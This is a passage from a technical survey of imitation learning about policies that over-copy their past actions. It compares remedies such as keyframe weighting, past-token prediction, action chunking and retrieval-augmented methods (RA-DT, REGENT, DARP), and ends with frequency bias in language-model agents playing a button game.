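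3. Give each step a weight $w_t$ that increases with this error.
4. Train the policy as usual, but multiply its error at each step by the weight.

The policy therefore minimises

$$\sum_t w_t\,\big(\pi_\theta(\tilde{o}_t) - a_t\big)^2, \qquad w_t = f\Big(\big(\psi(a_{t-1}, a_{t-2}, \dots) - a_t\big)^2\Big)$$

Wen and colleagues tried two choices of $f$. A step function gives the same high weight to every timestep whose error exceeds a chosen percentile, and a weight of 1 to the rest. A softmax makes the weight grow exponentially with the error.

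In the 100-step traffic-light recording, the policy has 99 actions to predict, and only one is a switch. Without weighting, the switch has 1% of the total weight. With a weight of 50, its share becomes

$$\frac{50}{50 + 98} = 34\%$$

A policy that always copies now has a weighted error of 34%. A policy that uses the light and errs on 3% of steps still has a weighted error of about 3%, provided its mistakes are no more common at the switch than elsewhere. Under that assumption, any weight above about 3 would reverse the ranking.

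The method adds little computation. Calculating the weights took less than 15 minutes even for the largest dataset, and the same weights can be reused for any number of policies. The trained policy runs as fast as an ordinary one.

In the driving simulator, keyframe weighting raised the share of completed drives from 33.0% to 43.4%. But a policy with a single frame and a speed reading completed 42.7%, so the method only made up for the harm from adding history. Keyframe weighting was more useful when the speed was hidden, with 36.8% of drives completed, compared with 25.7% for plain cloning with history and 9.2% for a single frame. With camera images of the MuJoCo robots, softmax weights raised the reward from 740 to 951 in Hopper, from 615 to 819 in HalfCheetah and from 614 to 769 in Walker2d. Step weights did worse in all three, and in HalfCheetah they lowered the reward to 470.

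Two measurements suggest that the gain came partly from less copying. With the speed hidden, the driving policy's actions became harder to predict from its past actions, and the prediction error rose from 0.741 to 1.305, closer to the expert's 1.602. Keyframe weighting also nearly halved the share of moving cars that stopped when Chuang and colleagues froze the earlier frames.

Wen and colleagues also tried other ways of choosing the weights for policies given the speed reading. Giving more weight to rare actions reduced the share of completed drives to 20.3%, and repeatedly raising the weight of steps the policy got wrong reduced it to 3.0%. So emphasising rare or difficult steps in general didn't help. The failure of rare-action weighting also suggests that these policies were repeating their last action, not just favouring the most common action in the data.

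With the speed hidden, the weighted policy had a lower error than plain cloning both at the changes and everywhere else. The pattern was much the same on the training data, which is odd because plain cloning minimises the unweighted error directly. Wen and colleagues suggest that the weights may help the optimiser avoid a shortcut. If so, some policies learn to copy because copying is an easy solution to reach, even when the same network could fit the demonstrations better without copying.

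When the weights were too steep, the policy fitted ordinary steps badly and sometimes couldn't stay in its lane. Weighting can also emphasize mistakes in the demonstrations, because an accidental tap on the brake is as hard to predict from past actions as a real response to a pedestrian, and so receives a similar weight. Wen and colleagues didn't encounter this problem, but their demonstrators were computer programs. With human demonstrations, it would be sensible to inspect the most heavily weighted steps before training.

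### Predicting the change in action

Chuang and colleagues redesigned the network so that information from the history reaches the policy through a separate channel.

1. A memory network receives the whole history and learns to predict the change in action, $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$.
2. A policy network receives the current frame and an internal layer of the memory network, $m_t$, and learns to predict the action $a_t$.
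3. The two networks train together, but a barrier called a stop-gradient prevents the policy's errors from altering the memory network.

The aim is for the memory to contain what the previous action can't reveal about the next one. In information theory, this quantity is the conditional mutual information $I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1})$. It is hard to maximise directly, so Chuang and colleagues derived a lower bound. Once the previous action is known, the next action and the change in action determine each other, which gives

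$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) = H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t, a_{t-1}) \;\geq\; H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty in bits. The inequality holds because learning the previous action can't increase the average uncertainty about the change. The first term on the right depends only on the demonstrations, so training can raise the bound only by making the change easier to predict from the memory.

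This doesn't force the previous action out of the memory. At a green light, the change in action is large if the driver was braking and zero if the driver was already accelerating, so the previous action helps to predict it. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective can't guarantee the previous action's removal. When they trained a network to recover the previous action from each policy's features, the error was 7.50 × 10⁻² for their method and 4.83 × 10⁻² for plain cloning with history, so their method's memory held less information about the previous action but still some.

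The 2021 and 2022 studies both tested policies on 100 drives in dense traffic.

| Training method | 2021, speed given | 2021, speed hidden | 2022, speed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frame | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Plain cloning with history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Hiding the history at random | 34.0 | 25.3 | 35.6 |
| Adversary | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Keyframe weighting | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
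| Predicting the change in action | not tested | not tested | 52.0 |

The figures are average numbers of completed drives. With the speed hidden, plain cloning with history completed noticeably more drives in the 2022 results than in the 2021 results, so the methods are best compared within a column. Predicting the change in action also helped in a town absent from the demonstrations, where it raised completed drives in dense traffic from 15.3 to 25.7. With camera images of the MuJoCo robots, this method did better than keyframe weighting in HalfCheetah and Walker2d and slightly worse in Hopper. It needs more computation than keyframe weighting because the second network has to run whenever the policy acts.

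The full method from Chuang and colleagues completed 52.0 drives. This fell to 45.0 without the stop-gradient, and to 41.3 when the memory network learned to predict the next action instead of the change in action. The memory network couldn't complete any drives on its own. When they trained it to predict the previous action, which by their argument should have been the worst choice, the method completed 47.0 drives, 12.9 more than plain cloning with history. So about 70% of the gain survived even when the memory was trained to hold the information it was supposed to exclude. Keeping the history in a separate channel and giving the policy the current frame directly may matter more than removing the previous action.

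### Training a policy to remember its past actions

Torne and colleagues designed past-token prediction to keep information about past actions, because the predictability test had suggested that diffusion policies make too little use of their past.

An ordinary policy of this kind receives the observations from step $t-k$ to step $t$ and predicts actions from step $t$ onwards. With past-token prediction, it also has to output the actions already taken:

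$$\hat{a}_{t-k:t+h} = \pi_\theta(o_{t-k:t})$$

Here $h$ is how far ahead the policy predicts. The past actions are targets, not inputs, so the network has to infer them from the observations. Supplying the previous 16 actions as inputs, without training the policy to predict them, didn't help.

Training on long image histories uses a lot of memory, so Torne and colleagues trained the policy in stages. They first trained the image encoder on two frames at a time, then froze it and stored its output for every frame. Finally, they trained the rest of the policy on long sequences of these outputs. This matched ordinary training in a fifth of the time.

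While the robot is running, the method also lets the policy sample several sequences of past and future actions, then carry out the future actions from the sequence whose past actions best match what the robot did. On three difficult tasks, choosing among five samples added about 5% to the success rate.

Averaging the published results over six simulated tasks gives these success rates:

| Type of policy | Almost no history | History | History with past-token prediction |
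|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 50% | 17% | 81% |
| Regression | 31% | 65% | 68% |

On four real-robot tasks that required memory, policies trained with past-token prediction succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 15% for policies with almost no history. In simulation, the method helped diffusion policies almost exclusively. Plain regression policies with history already succeeded in 100% and 89% of trials on the two simulated tasks designed to need memory.

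The evidence that past-token prediction improves performance is stronger than the evidence that weak dependence on past actions caused the original failures. A robot that is failing for some other reason may also move erratically, which makes its actions hard to predict. Torne and colleagues measured predictability on three tasks, and on two of them the diffusion policies with history but no past-token prediction never succeeded. Their weak dependence on past actions may therefore have been as much a result of failure as a cause of it.

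Agarwal and colleagues re-tested the method in 2026 and found another possible cause, the transformer design that Torne and colleagues had used. This design often collapses with long histories, and enlarging it didn't fix this. All the ordinary long-history policies in the re-test already predicted past actions, because the original diffusion policy software does so, and some still performed badly. When Agarwal and colleagues removed past-action prediction from their convolutional network, the effect varied with the task and the amount of data, and they called the benefit of this prediction on its own "unclear".

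They also found that freezing the encoder contributed to the method's success in most of their tasks, although Torne and colleagues had presented it only as a way to save computation. Choosing among samples while the robot was running made almost no difference, raising successes from 175 to 176 in 200 trials on one task and from 188 to 190 on another. They trained each of these policies only once, and their re-test didn't reproduce the original method exactly.

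Freezing the encoder has shown a benefit, but Mark and colleagues reported that it did harm. The studies used different networks, tasks and amounts of data, any of which could explain the disagreement. A frozen encoder may limit overfitting when demonstrations are scarce, but it may also miss details that matter only over a long history. Anyone who freezes an encoder to save time should compare the resulting policy with one trained in full.

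Mark and colleagues also offer a reason why past-token prediction helps with some tasks and not others. In their real-robot tests, it helped when the robot had to swap mugs or rebuild a stack of pieces, where past movements show how far the robot has got. It helped little in a search through drawers. There, the robot moves away from a drawer in the same way after finding it empty and after failing to grasp the key, so its past movements don't distinguish the two cases.

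Agarwal and colleagues instead trained one policy on a mixture of history lengths. When data is scarce, training starts with the shortest history and adds longer ones during the first half. After that, 80% of training steps use the full history and the rest use shorter ones. On three tasks with half the usual data, this policy succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best ordinary long-history policy and matched the best short-history policy. They designed the method to reduce overfitting and didn't measure copying. Even a short history can reveal the last action, so a policy trained this way still needs to be tested for copying.

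### Predicting actions in blocks

Many recent robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a block of future actions at once. This can make copying less effective at reducing the training loss, because the previous action usually predicts distant actions less accurately than it predicts the next one.

In the traffic light example, predicting blocks of actions raises a copying policy's error rate. Suppose the policy has to predict the next 25 actions at each of the 99 steps and fills every block with the previous action. The block that starts at the switch is entirely wrong, the one before it has 24 wrong actions, and so on down to one. That makes 325 errors in 2,475 predictions, or 13%, compared with 1% when it predicts one action at a time.

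Most of those errors are unavoidable, however. Nobody can tell from a red light exactly when it will turn green, so a policy that looks at the light makes 300 of the same errors. If it also misreads the light on 3% of steps, its total error is about 15%, which is still higher than the error from copying. But if the expert's next move is foreseeable, as when a bend is visible 25 steps ahead, a policy that looks at the road could have an error of about 3%, while copying would remain at 13%. Blocks should therefore discourage copying before foreseeable changes but have little effect before sudden ones.

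Robot-arm tasks contain many predictable changes, such as closing the gripper when it reaches a cup. This may help explain why longer blocks of actions improved policies with history in Mark and colleagues' simulated password task. Policies that received the true state of the task, and so didn't need history, performed about the same with blocks of 50 actions as with blocks of 10. This suggests that longer blocks helped the other policies learn from their history.

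Executing a long block of actions delays reactions. If a policy executes $k$ actions before observing again, it responds to an event at a random moment after an average delay of $(k-1)/2$ steps. With Torne and colleagues' eight-action blocks, the average delay is 3.5 steps. With Park and Levine's 25-action blocks, at 50 steps per second, the delay is 0.24 seconds on average and 0.48 seconds at worst, which could matter if a person reaches into the robot's path.

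Action blocks can also prolong copying that training has failed to prevent. If a policy has a 5% chance of switching from its old action at each decision, it takes 20 decisions to switch on average. If each decision commits it to eight steps and the chance per decision stays the same, the old action lasts about 160 steps instead of 20.

An engineer can avoid much of this by training a policy to predict a long block of actions and executing only the first few. Torne and colleagues tested the extreme case, with policies trained with past-token prediction that executed one action at a time. Extending the history from 2 frames to 16 raised success from 5% to 51% on a two-arm transport task and from 2% to 81% on a long placing task. Long-history policies that executed eight actions at a time reached 67% and 93%, so reacting faster lowered success somewhat, and it also requires the network to run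 more often. On their real robots, Torne and colleagues thinned out the history and used longer blocks to limit computing time, and they acknowledge that both choices make a policy less reactive.

### A proposed test for choosing a method

An adversary and past-token prediction have opposite effects on how much a policy relies on past actions, so the wrong choice could make the policy worse. The action predictability ratio could help an engineer choose between them. It compares how well past actions predict the expert's next action with how well they predict the policy's. This use of the ratio is a proposal, and none of these studies tested it as a rule for choosing a training method.

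1. **Measure the ratio for the policy and for a clone without history.** Make a diffusion policy start each action from the same random numbers, so that sampling noise doesn't lower the ratio. Use the same number of past actions throughout. Torne and colleagues describe using one in their main text and 15 in their appendix, and a single action can't show whether an arm is speeding up or slowing down.
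2. **If the log ratio is clearly above zero and above that of the history-free clone, reduce the influence of past actions.** Keyframe weighting is the cheapest method to try first. Predicting the change in action is the better-supported next step for camera images, and an adversary for small inputs such as joint positions.
3. **If the log ratio is clearly below zero, try to preserve past actions.** First check that the same network works with a short history, since a poor design can also produce erratic movement. Then try past-token prediction or longer predicted blocks.
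4. **If the log ratio is near zero, leave past actions alone.** Gaps in the demonstrations are then a more likely cause of failure.

Torne and colleagues' results give the rule some support. Past-token prediction raised average success by 64 percentage points for their diffusion policies, which were less predictable than the expert, but by only 3 points for their regression policies, which were more predictable than the expert. However, they measured predictability on only three of the six tasks, and nobody tested the diffusion policies with a method that removes past actions.

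The regression policies also show how the rule could mislead. They were more predictable than the expert, but adding history had roughly doubled their success rate. A ratio above zero is therefore a reason to change how the policy learns from its history, but not necessarily to remove that history. A policy can also move erratically most of the time and still copy at the few steps where the expert changes action. An average can miss this, so the engineer should also measure reaction delay at those steps.

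To test the rule directly, researchers could take some policies with positive ratios and some with negative ratios, and train each one once with keyframe weighting and once with past-token prediction. The rule would be useful if the ratio, measured beforehand, usually predicted which method did better in rollouts.

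## Imitating from retrieved demonstrations

A retrieval-augmented policy stores its demonstrations and looks up similar ones as it acts, whereas an ordinary cloned policy uses them only during training. The retrieved demonstrations can help the policy change its action at the right moment, or give it another action to over-copy.

Suppose the store holds 400 frames of a driver who waits at a traffic light and pulls away only in the last frame, when the light turns green. A car that uses this store now sees its own light turn green. If the similarity measure is sensitive to the light's colour, the lookup returns the last frame and the car correctly pulls away. But the light may fill only a few pixels. If the measure compares whole images and the colour barely affects the result, the closest match will almost certainly be a waiting frame, and a car that copies it will stay where it is.

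### Retrieval that only selects training data

Some teams use retrieval only before training, to find extra demonstrations. The trained policy doesn't retrieve anything, so it has no retrieved action to copy. *COLLAGE* (Kumar, Dass and colleagues, 2025) used this approach for robot-arm tasks with only five demonstrations each.

1. Cut the five demonstrations into short segments and search a large collection for segments with similar appearance, motion or 3D shape. A separate search compares the written instructions.
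2. Train a small policy on each of the four sets this produces.
3. Score each set $f$ by how well its policy $\pi_f$ predicts the actions in the five demonstrations, $S_f = \sum \log \pi_f(a \mid s, \ell)$, where $s$ is the state and $\ell$ the instruction.
4. Turn the scores into weights, $w_f = e^{S_f/\tau} / \sum_{f'} e^{S_{f'}/\tau}$. A small $\tau$ strongly favours the best set.
5. Train the final policy on the five demonstrations and the retrieved segments, drawing on each set in proportion to its weight.

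Retrieving demonstrations by several measures of similarity protects against the failures of any one measure. For a robot learning to open a book, searching by motion tended to return clips of a cloth being unfolded. For one learning to stir a bowl, searching by appearance tended to return clips of objects being placed in bowls.

On ten simulated LIBERO tasks, the method succeeded in 50.5% of trials on average, compared with 34.8% for cloning from the five demonstrations alone. Weighting the four sets equally gave 46.9%, so about three quarters of the gain came from adding retrieved data and the rest from the method's choice of weights. Kumar and colleagues also report a relative improvement of 57.4% over the best alternative on six real-robot tasks, where the method searched 30,000 episodes from the public DROID collection.

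The experiments measured success rather than copying, and this kind of retrieval could still encourage copying during training. The retrieved segments change how often each action appears in the data, so they can strengthen a preference for the most common one. The scores are also a form of prediction accuracy on recordings, which can be higher for policies that copy. The most useful set didn't always score highest. In a Lego-stacking task, the set chosen by appearance received a weight of 0.60 and the set chosen by shape 0.28, although shape was the best single measure on the real robot.

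### Weighting the neighbours

A policy that retrieves while acting usually finds several stored situations, or neighbours, and they may disagree. A common rule gives each neighbour a weight that falls with its distance $d$ from the current situation:

$$w = e^{-d/\text{scale}}$$

Suppose one neighbour at distance 0.1 went right and four at distance 0.5 went left. With a scale of 0.1, the near neighbour has a weight of $e^{-1} = 0.368$ and the other four have a combined weight of $4e^{-5} = 0.027$, so "right" gets 93% of the total. With a scale of 0.5, the weights are $e^{-0.2} = 0.819$ and $4e^{-1} = 1.472$, so "left" gets 64%.

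| Scale | Share for "right" | Share for "left" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 7% |
| 0.29 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 64% |
| Very large | 20% | 80% |

A small scale makes the policy copy its nearest neighbour, including any slip the demonstrator made there. A large scale makes it copy the most frequent action among its neighbours, which may be wrong if most of them came from a different kind of situation. No scale is right for every case, because distance doesn't measure whether a difference between two situations matters.

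Counting neighbours is especially misleading when they are near-duplicates. If the four neighbours that went left are successive frames of one recording, they show only one decision by one driver. Keeping only one of them would raise the share for "right" from 36% to 69% at a scale of 0.5.

Averaging can also produce an action that none of the demonstrators took. If right is +1 and left is −1, the weighted average at a scale of 0.5 is −0.29, a gentle left turn. If the demonstrators were steering around a tree, this turn could drive the car into it.

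### The Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer

Learned policies can use retrieved demonstrations for more than voting on an action. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (Schmied, Paischer and colleagues, 2024) adds a store of experience to the Decision Transformer, which is conditioned on a target reward. The resulting system, RA-DT, works in four steps.

1. **Store.** Cut recorded episodes into segments, usually of 50 steps. For each one, save a list of numbers that summarises it, together with the segment itself and the 50 steps that followed.
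2. **Search.** Summarise the agent's own recent steps in the same way. Compare this summary with the stored ones by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and keep the 50 best matches.
3. **Reweight.** Rank those matches by $s_{\text{ret}} = s_{\text{rel}} + \alpha s_u$, where $s_{\text{rel}}$ is relevance (the cosine similarity), $s_u$ is utility, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. In training, a segment has a utility of 1 if it comes from the same task as the agent's recent steps and 0 otherwise. When the agent acts, utility is the total reward of the episode that contained the segment.
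4. **Use.** Pass the best segment to the network through cross-attention layers, which let the network draw on any part of that segment while it processes the agent's recent steps. In Meta-World and DMControl, the network receives the best four.

When the agent acts, the system scales relevance and utility to between 0 and 1 and adds them. A segment with relevance 0.95 from a poor episode with utility 0.1 scores 1.05. A less similar segment from a good episode, with relevance 0.70 and utility 0.9, scores 1.60, so the system retrieves it instead. Reweighting therefore makes the agent less likely to see a bad example, without requiring the network to recognise one.

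The store is empty at the start of a test and fills with the agent's own episodes, not an expert's. The agent can therefore retrieve a bad habit from one episode as an example in the next. Reweighting can't prevent this until some episode earns a reward, because until then all episodes have the same utility.

#### Examples that are too similar

Schmied and colleagues' training data came from agents that had practised each task many times, so many segments were nearly identical. In an appendix, they warn that retrieving only similar segments encourages the agent to copy and leaves it unable to produce high-reward actions when tested.

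This may be because each segment in the store includes what happened next, so a near-duplicate of the agent's situation practically contains the action that the network has to predict. The network can lower its training error by copying that action without learning how to choose one. During a test, the retrieved segment may come from one of the agent's own failures, and copying its next action repeats the failure.

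To counter this, they never retrieved a segment from the episode that the network was learning to predict. They removed stored segments whose similarity to another exceeded 0.98, and rejected any remaining match above that threshold during training. They also randomly dropped 20% of the query, which made the retrieved segments more varied. For Meta-World and DMControl, they mixed the query equally with a randomly chosen stored summary.

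Removing duplicates helped most in tests on a small grid. But the tests measured reward, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from less copying. Removing duplicates also changes how often each kind of behaviour appears in the store.

Examples can also be too different. When Schmied and colleagues replaced retrieval during training with random segments from any task, the agent learned to ignore them and improved little during tests. Random segments from the same task worked better, and retrieved segments worked best. So the examples have to be relevant enough for the agent to use, but not so similar that it can just copy the answer from them.

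#### Where retrieval helped

The gains were clearest in Dark-Room, a grid where the agent sees only its own coordinates and has to find an invisible goal. It earns a point for every step it spends at the goal. Schmied and colleagues trained agents on 80 goal positions and tested them on 20 others, with 40 trials for each. On all three grid sizes, RA-DT finished with the highest average reward of the methods they compared. It came close to the best possible score on the 10 × 10 grid, but not on the larger ones. A Decision Transformer without retrieval didn't improve from one trial to the next.

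RA-DT was also the only method that improved over 30 trials in unseen mazes, though its average reward there was 0.4, compared with 0.65 in the training mazes.

On held-out tasks from Meta-World, DMControl and Procgen, no method improved across trials. RA-DT still scored higher on average than the ordinary Decision Transformer in Meta-World (338 vs. 196) and DMControl (444 vs. 311). One task in each benchmark accounts for most of the Meta-World gain and all of the DMControl gain. On DMControl's walking task, RA-DT scored 878 and the Decision Transformer scored 189, but RA-DT's total on the other four tasks was slightly lower.

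The agent did no better with 29 episodes in its store than with none, which suggests that these gains didn't come from looking up stored episodes. They more likely came from something the network learned while training with retrieved segments.

#### Learning or copying

In some failed Dark-Room trials, the agent repeated a short loop until the episode ended. In one trial it kept moving two cells along and back, and in another it moved back and forth between two neighbouring cells. Schmied and colleagues describe this as a delusion, in which an agent treats its own past actions as evidence of what it should do. The loops might also have come from the retrieved segment, and these examples aren't enough to tell which source was responsible.

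In a more encouraging example, the retrieved segment led to the goal, and the agent imitated it at first and then found its own way there. In another, the segment ended in the wrong place, and the agent took a different route. The network attended strongly to the end of both segments, including the numbers that record the reward still to come, so it may have used those numbers to tell success from failure.

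This appears to conflict with their discussion, where they argue that training an agent to predict the next action can't teach it to tell good examples from bad. Both can be true if the agent relies on the reward labels to tell them apart. A network can learn that segments with high rewards predict what successful agents did next, without learning why those actions succeeded. Such a network couldn't recognise a bad action in an episode that ended well.

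Schmied and colleagues say it remains unclear how much such agents learn from their context and how much they copy it. This is hard to settle in grid-worlds, because once an agent has found an invisible goal, it should retrace the successful route. An agent that learns and one that copies would therefore behave alike.

### Blending a retrieved action with a learned one

*REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) starts with a simple agent called "Retrieve and Play", which finds the most similar stored state and repeats the action taken there. Although this agent only copies and has no trained policy, it matched or beat much larger agents trained on many tasks in environments that were new to all of them.

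REGENT blends this copied action with the output of a neural network:

$$\pi_{\text{REGENT}} = e^{-\lambda d}\,\pi_{\text{copy}} + \big(1 - e^{-\lambda d}\big)\,\pi_{\text{network}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance to the nearest stored state, scaled between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 10. The network receives the current state, the previous reward and the 19 nearest stored states with their rewards and actions.

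| Distance to nearest state | Weight on the copied action | Weight on the network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

REGENT is therefore designed to copy more when the match is closer. This is sensible if distance reflects the differences that matter for choosing an action, but in the traffic-light example the car would copy most strongly when only the colour of the light differed.

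With continuous actions, the network can partly offset the copied action. Suppose actions run from −1 to 1, the copied action is +1 and the correct action is −1. At a distance of 0.1, the network would have to output about −2.2 to bring the blend to −1, which it can do because its output can range from −10 to 10. Below a distance of about 0.02, it can't bring the blend all the way to −1, and below about 0.01 it can't make the blend negative. For games with discrete actions, Sridhar and colleagues use a softened version of the copied action, so these figures don't apply directly.

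One version of REGENT was trained on 145 simulated environments and another on 12 Procgen games, and both were tested on held-out environments. In Meta-World, Atari and Procgen, REGENT consistently outperformed Retrieve and Play, and both methods generally improved with more demonstrations. Both performed poorly in two very long Atari games and with two simulated robots whose bodies differed from those in the training data.

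Sridhar and colleagues call the blend "key to REGENT", because without it the agent did no better than a random agent in new environments. The network alone couldn't make use of the 19 neighbours in its input. This suggests that much of REGENT's success in new environments depends on copying. Its lead over Retrieve and Play shows that the network also adds something. In examples from Pong, the network usually picked the same action as copying would have, but it chose a better one at some important moments.

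They also made the environments less predictable with sticky actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new one. This happened on 5% of steps in Atari and 20% in Procgen. They describe this as a check against replaying demonstrations. It penalises an agent that plays back a whole recording regardless of events, but it doesn't rule out copying one action at a time, since Retrieve and Play finds a new match at every step and also did well under these conditions.

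Their theory has a related limitation. For discrete actions, they prove that the gap between the expert's total reward and REGENT's is at most

$$\min\big\{H,\; H^2(1 - e^{-\lambda d_I})\big\}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $d_I$ is the distance from the most isolated possible state to its nearest demonstration. With 100 steps and $\lambda = 10$, this is informative only if $d_I$ is below about 0.001. Otherwise it says that the agent can lose at most 100 points out of 100. The bound also shrinks to zero as $d_I$ does, which is possible only if nearly identical states call for the same action.

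### Learning from the difference between two situations

Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, gave the network the information that a distance leaves out, namely how the stored situation differs from the current one. Their method, DARP, predicts

$$\hat{a}_q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_\theta\big(s_i,\; a_i,\; s_i - s_q\big)$$

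where $s_q$ is the current state, $s_i$ and $a_i$ are the state and action of neighbour $i$, and $k$ is the number of neighbours. The network $f_\theta$ proposes one action for each neighbour, and the policy takes the average.

In the traffic-light example, the network receives a waiting neighbour, in which the light was red and the driver braked, and the difference $s_i - s_q$, which shows that the light is now green. The network could therefore learn to propose the throttle even though the neighbour braked. Retrieve and Play can't do this, because it doesn't take the difference as input.

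Pfeifer and colleagues tested DARP on four simulated walking or running robots, with 100 trials for each result. "Smoothed cloning" in the table is an ordinary policy that they penalised during training for giving different actions to neighbouring states, and it retrieves nothing when it acts.

| Task | Retrieve and Play | REGENT | Behaviour cloning | Smoothed cloning | DARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
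| Hopper | 712 | 1,819 | 2,314 | 2,794 | 3,546 |
| Ant | −306 | −302 | 2,376 | 3,869 | 4,383 |
| Walker | 419 | 507 | 2,658 | 4,371 | 4,894 |
| HalfCheetah | −179 | 170 | 1,063 | 702 | 5,515 |

Copying the nearest action works so badly here that DARP must be doing more than that. REGENT scores close to Retrieve and Play in Ant and Walker, which is consistent with mostly copying, but other faults could produce the same scores. Pfeifer and colleagues ran REGENT themselves, and Sridhar and colleagues designed it to adapt to new environments rather than to imitate an expert closely in a familiar one.

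Smoothed cloning achieved about three quarters of DARP's gain over behaviour cloning in Ant and Walker, so most of the benefit in those tasks may come from making the policy act similarly in similar states, which requires no lookup during a rollout. In HalfCheetah, smoothing lowered the score, so the explanation must be different.

In six simulated robot-arm tasks, DARP raised success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points over behaviour cloning. On a real robot that had to screw a leg into a tabletop, success rose from 44% to 92% in 50 trials. With demonstrations from people instead of trained agents, success at stacking cubes rose from 45% to 60%.

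#### How much DARP relies on retrieved actions

Pfeifer and colleagues also trained a version of DARP without its neighbours' actions, and found only a modest effect on cube stacking. Removing the difference vectors hurt performance much more. DARP can therefore do most of this task without retrieved actions. But this doesn't show that the full version ignores them, since a network may rely on an input even if it could have learned to work without it.

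For cube stacking, the policy worked best when it averaged about 500 neighbours from a dataset of 4,200 steps, and it did badly with very few. Each of the 500 neighbours contributes 0.2% of the average, so one misleading example has little effect. But many neighbours with the same unsuitable action could still mislead the policy.

Pfeifer and colleagues prove that averaging over neighbours smooths a policy, but their proof covers a simpler version of DARP in which the network receives only the neighbour's state. Such smoothing would be harmful at a traffic light, where a small change in the situation calls for a very different action. In DARP itself, the network also receives $s_i - s_q$, and subtracting this from $s_i$ gives the current state exactly. The network could therefore use only the current state and reproduce any ordinary policy, however abruptly that policy changes. This means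 DARP can respond to the light, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will be smooth.

In a maze where nearby positions can require opposite actions, DARP succeeded in 57% of trials and behaviour cloning in 25%. So retrieval can work at sharp boundaries, but the success rate doesn't show how many of DARP's failures involved following a neighbour from the wrong side of a wall.

DARP may do well because it copes better with unfamiliar states. Pfeifer and colleagues examined six pairs of rollouts in which behaviour cloning failed and DARP succeeded. Where the rewards in each pair diverged, the state was unusual compared with the training data, but the differences between that state and its neighbours were not unusual. In another test, they let a cloned policy drift towards failure and handed control to DARP at ten-step intervals. DARP could recover until about halfway through a cube-stacking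 run and about 80% of the way through a Hopper run. These results suggest that retrieval helps when demonstrations cover too few situations, whether or not the cloned policy was copying.

One detail could bring back the original copycat problem. To find neighbours, DARP compares recent states as well as the current one:

$$d(s_q, s_i) = \sum_{n=0}^{\ell-1} \lVert s_{q,-n} - s_{i,-n} \rVert\, e^{-\gamma n}$$

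Here $n$ counts steps back in time, $\ell$ is the number of states compared, and a larger $\gamma$ reduces the influence of older states. In cube stacking, DARP did worse than behaviour cloning when its search used little or no history. But when the search includes history, a robot that has been standing still will tend to match moments when the demonstrator was standing still, and so retrieve more examples of waiting. An engineer who adds history should repeat the action predictability and reaction delay tests.

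### Planting a wrong action

The published results compare rewards and success rates, which don't show whether a policy followed a good example or copied a bad one. Schmied and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they examined two retrieved segments in Dark-Room, but the segments differed in their routes, outcomes and reward labels, and two examples are too few to estimate how often policies copy.

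A more direct test would retrieve an action that is plausible but wrong and count how often the policy follows it.

1. Choose moments at which the current observation is enough to determine the correct action, such as a clear view of a green light.
2. Run the policy with a retrieved example that shows the correct action, and record its choice.
3. Keep the current observation and recent history the same, but replace the example with one that shows a wrong action. Use a real example from a similar-looking situation if possible, because changing only the recorded action could make it inconsistent with what happened next.
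4. Repeat this at many moments and calculate

$$F = P(\text{wrong action} \mid \text{wrong example}) - P(\text{wrong action} \mid \text{correct example})$$

If the policy takes the wrong action in 70 of 200 cases when given the wrong example and in 10 of 200 when given the correct one, then $F = 0.35 - 0.05 = 0.30$. The subtraction removes mistakes the policy would have made anyway.

A policy with $F = 0$ might have learned to ignore its store, like the agents that Schmied and colleagues trained on random segments. The test therefore also needs moments when only the store contains the answer, such as the position of an invisible goal. A useful policy should follow the retrieved examples at those moments and disregard them when its observations show that they are wrong.

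How to run the test depends on the method's design. REGENT's formula moves a continuous action 37% of the way towards the copied one at a distance of 0.1, even if its network ignores the example, so the tester should vary the distance and measure how much the network offsets this shift. With DARP, changing one neighbour in 500 would show almost nothing, so the tester should change 10%, then half, then all of them. With RA-DT, the tester could give the same wrong segment a high reward label in one run and a low one in another. If the agent follows the segment only when the label is high, it is responding to the label and not copying everything it retrieves.

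If a policy often follows wrong examples, the easiest place to start is the store of demonstrations. An engineer can remove near-duplicates, check that the distance measure is sensitive to the details that change the correct action, and reject matches that are too far away to be useful. If that isn't enough, the policy needs training in which retrieved actions are sometimes wrong, so that following them no longer lowers the training error.

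## Repeated actions in language-model agents

A language-model agent builds up its own set of examples as it works. After the model writes an action, software carries it out and adds the action and its result to the prompt for the next step. After fifty steps, the prompt contains all fifty actions, including mistakes. The model may copy them, just as a retrieval-augmented policy may copy actions from its store.

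Language models are also first trained by imitation. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of writing, which is close to behaviour cloning with tokens as the actions.

### A game with ten buttons

Researchers often test language-model agents on bandits, games in which a player repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues used a room with ten coloured buttons. Each button has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, and each press gives that average plus random noise. The player has 50 presses to collect as much reward as possible.

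The model receives the game only as text. The prompt contains the goal, instructions to give a short line of reasoning and an answer such as ACTION=red, and a log of every press so far with its reward. The model's weights stay fixed during the game, so it can learn about the buttons only from this log. Suppose the log shows one press of red with a reward of 0.5 and two presses of green with rewards of 0.3 and 0.24. A sensible player would rate red above green, but would also try the colours it hasn't pressed yet.

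### The frequency-bias test

To measure frequency bias, the tendency to choose the most common action in the context, Schmied and colleagues wrote the logs themselves.

1. Let a random player press between 2 and 10 buttons, and record the presses and rewards.
2. Repeat the last action in the log between 0 and 100 more times.
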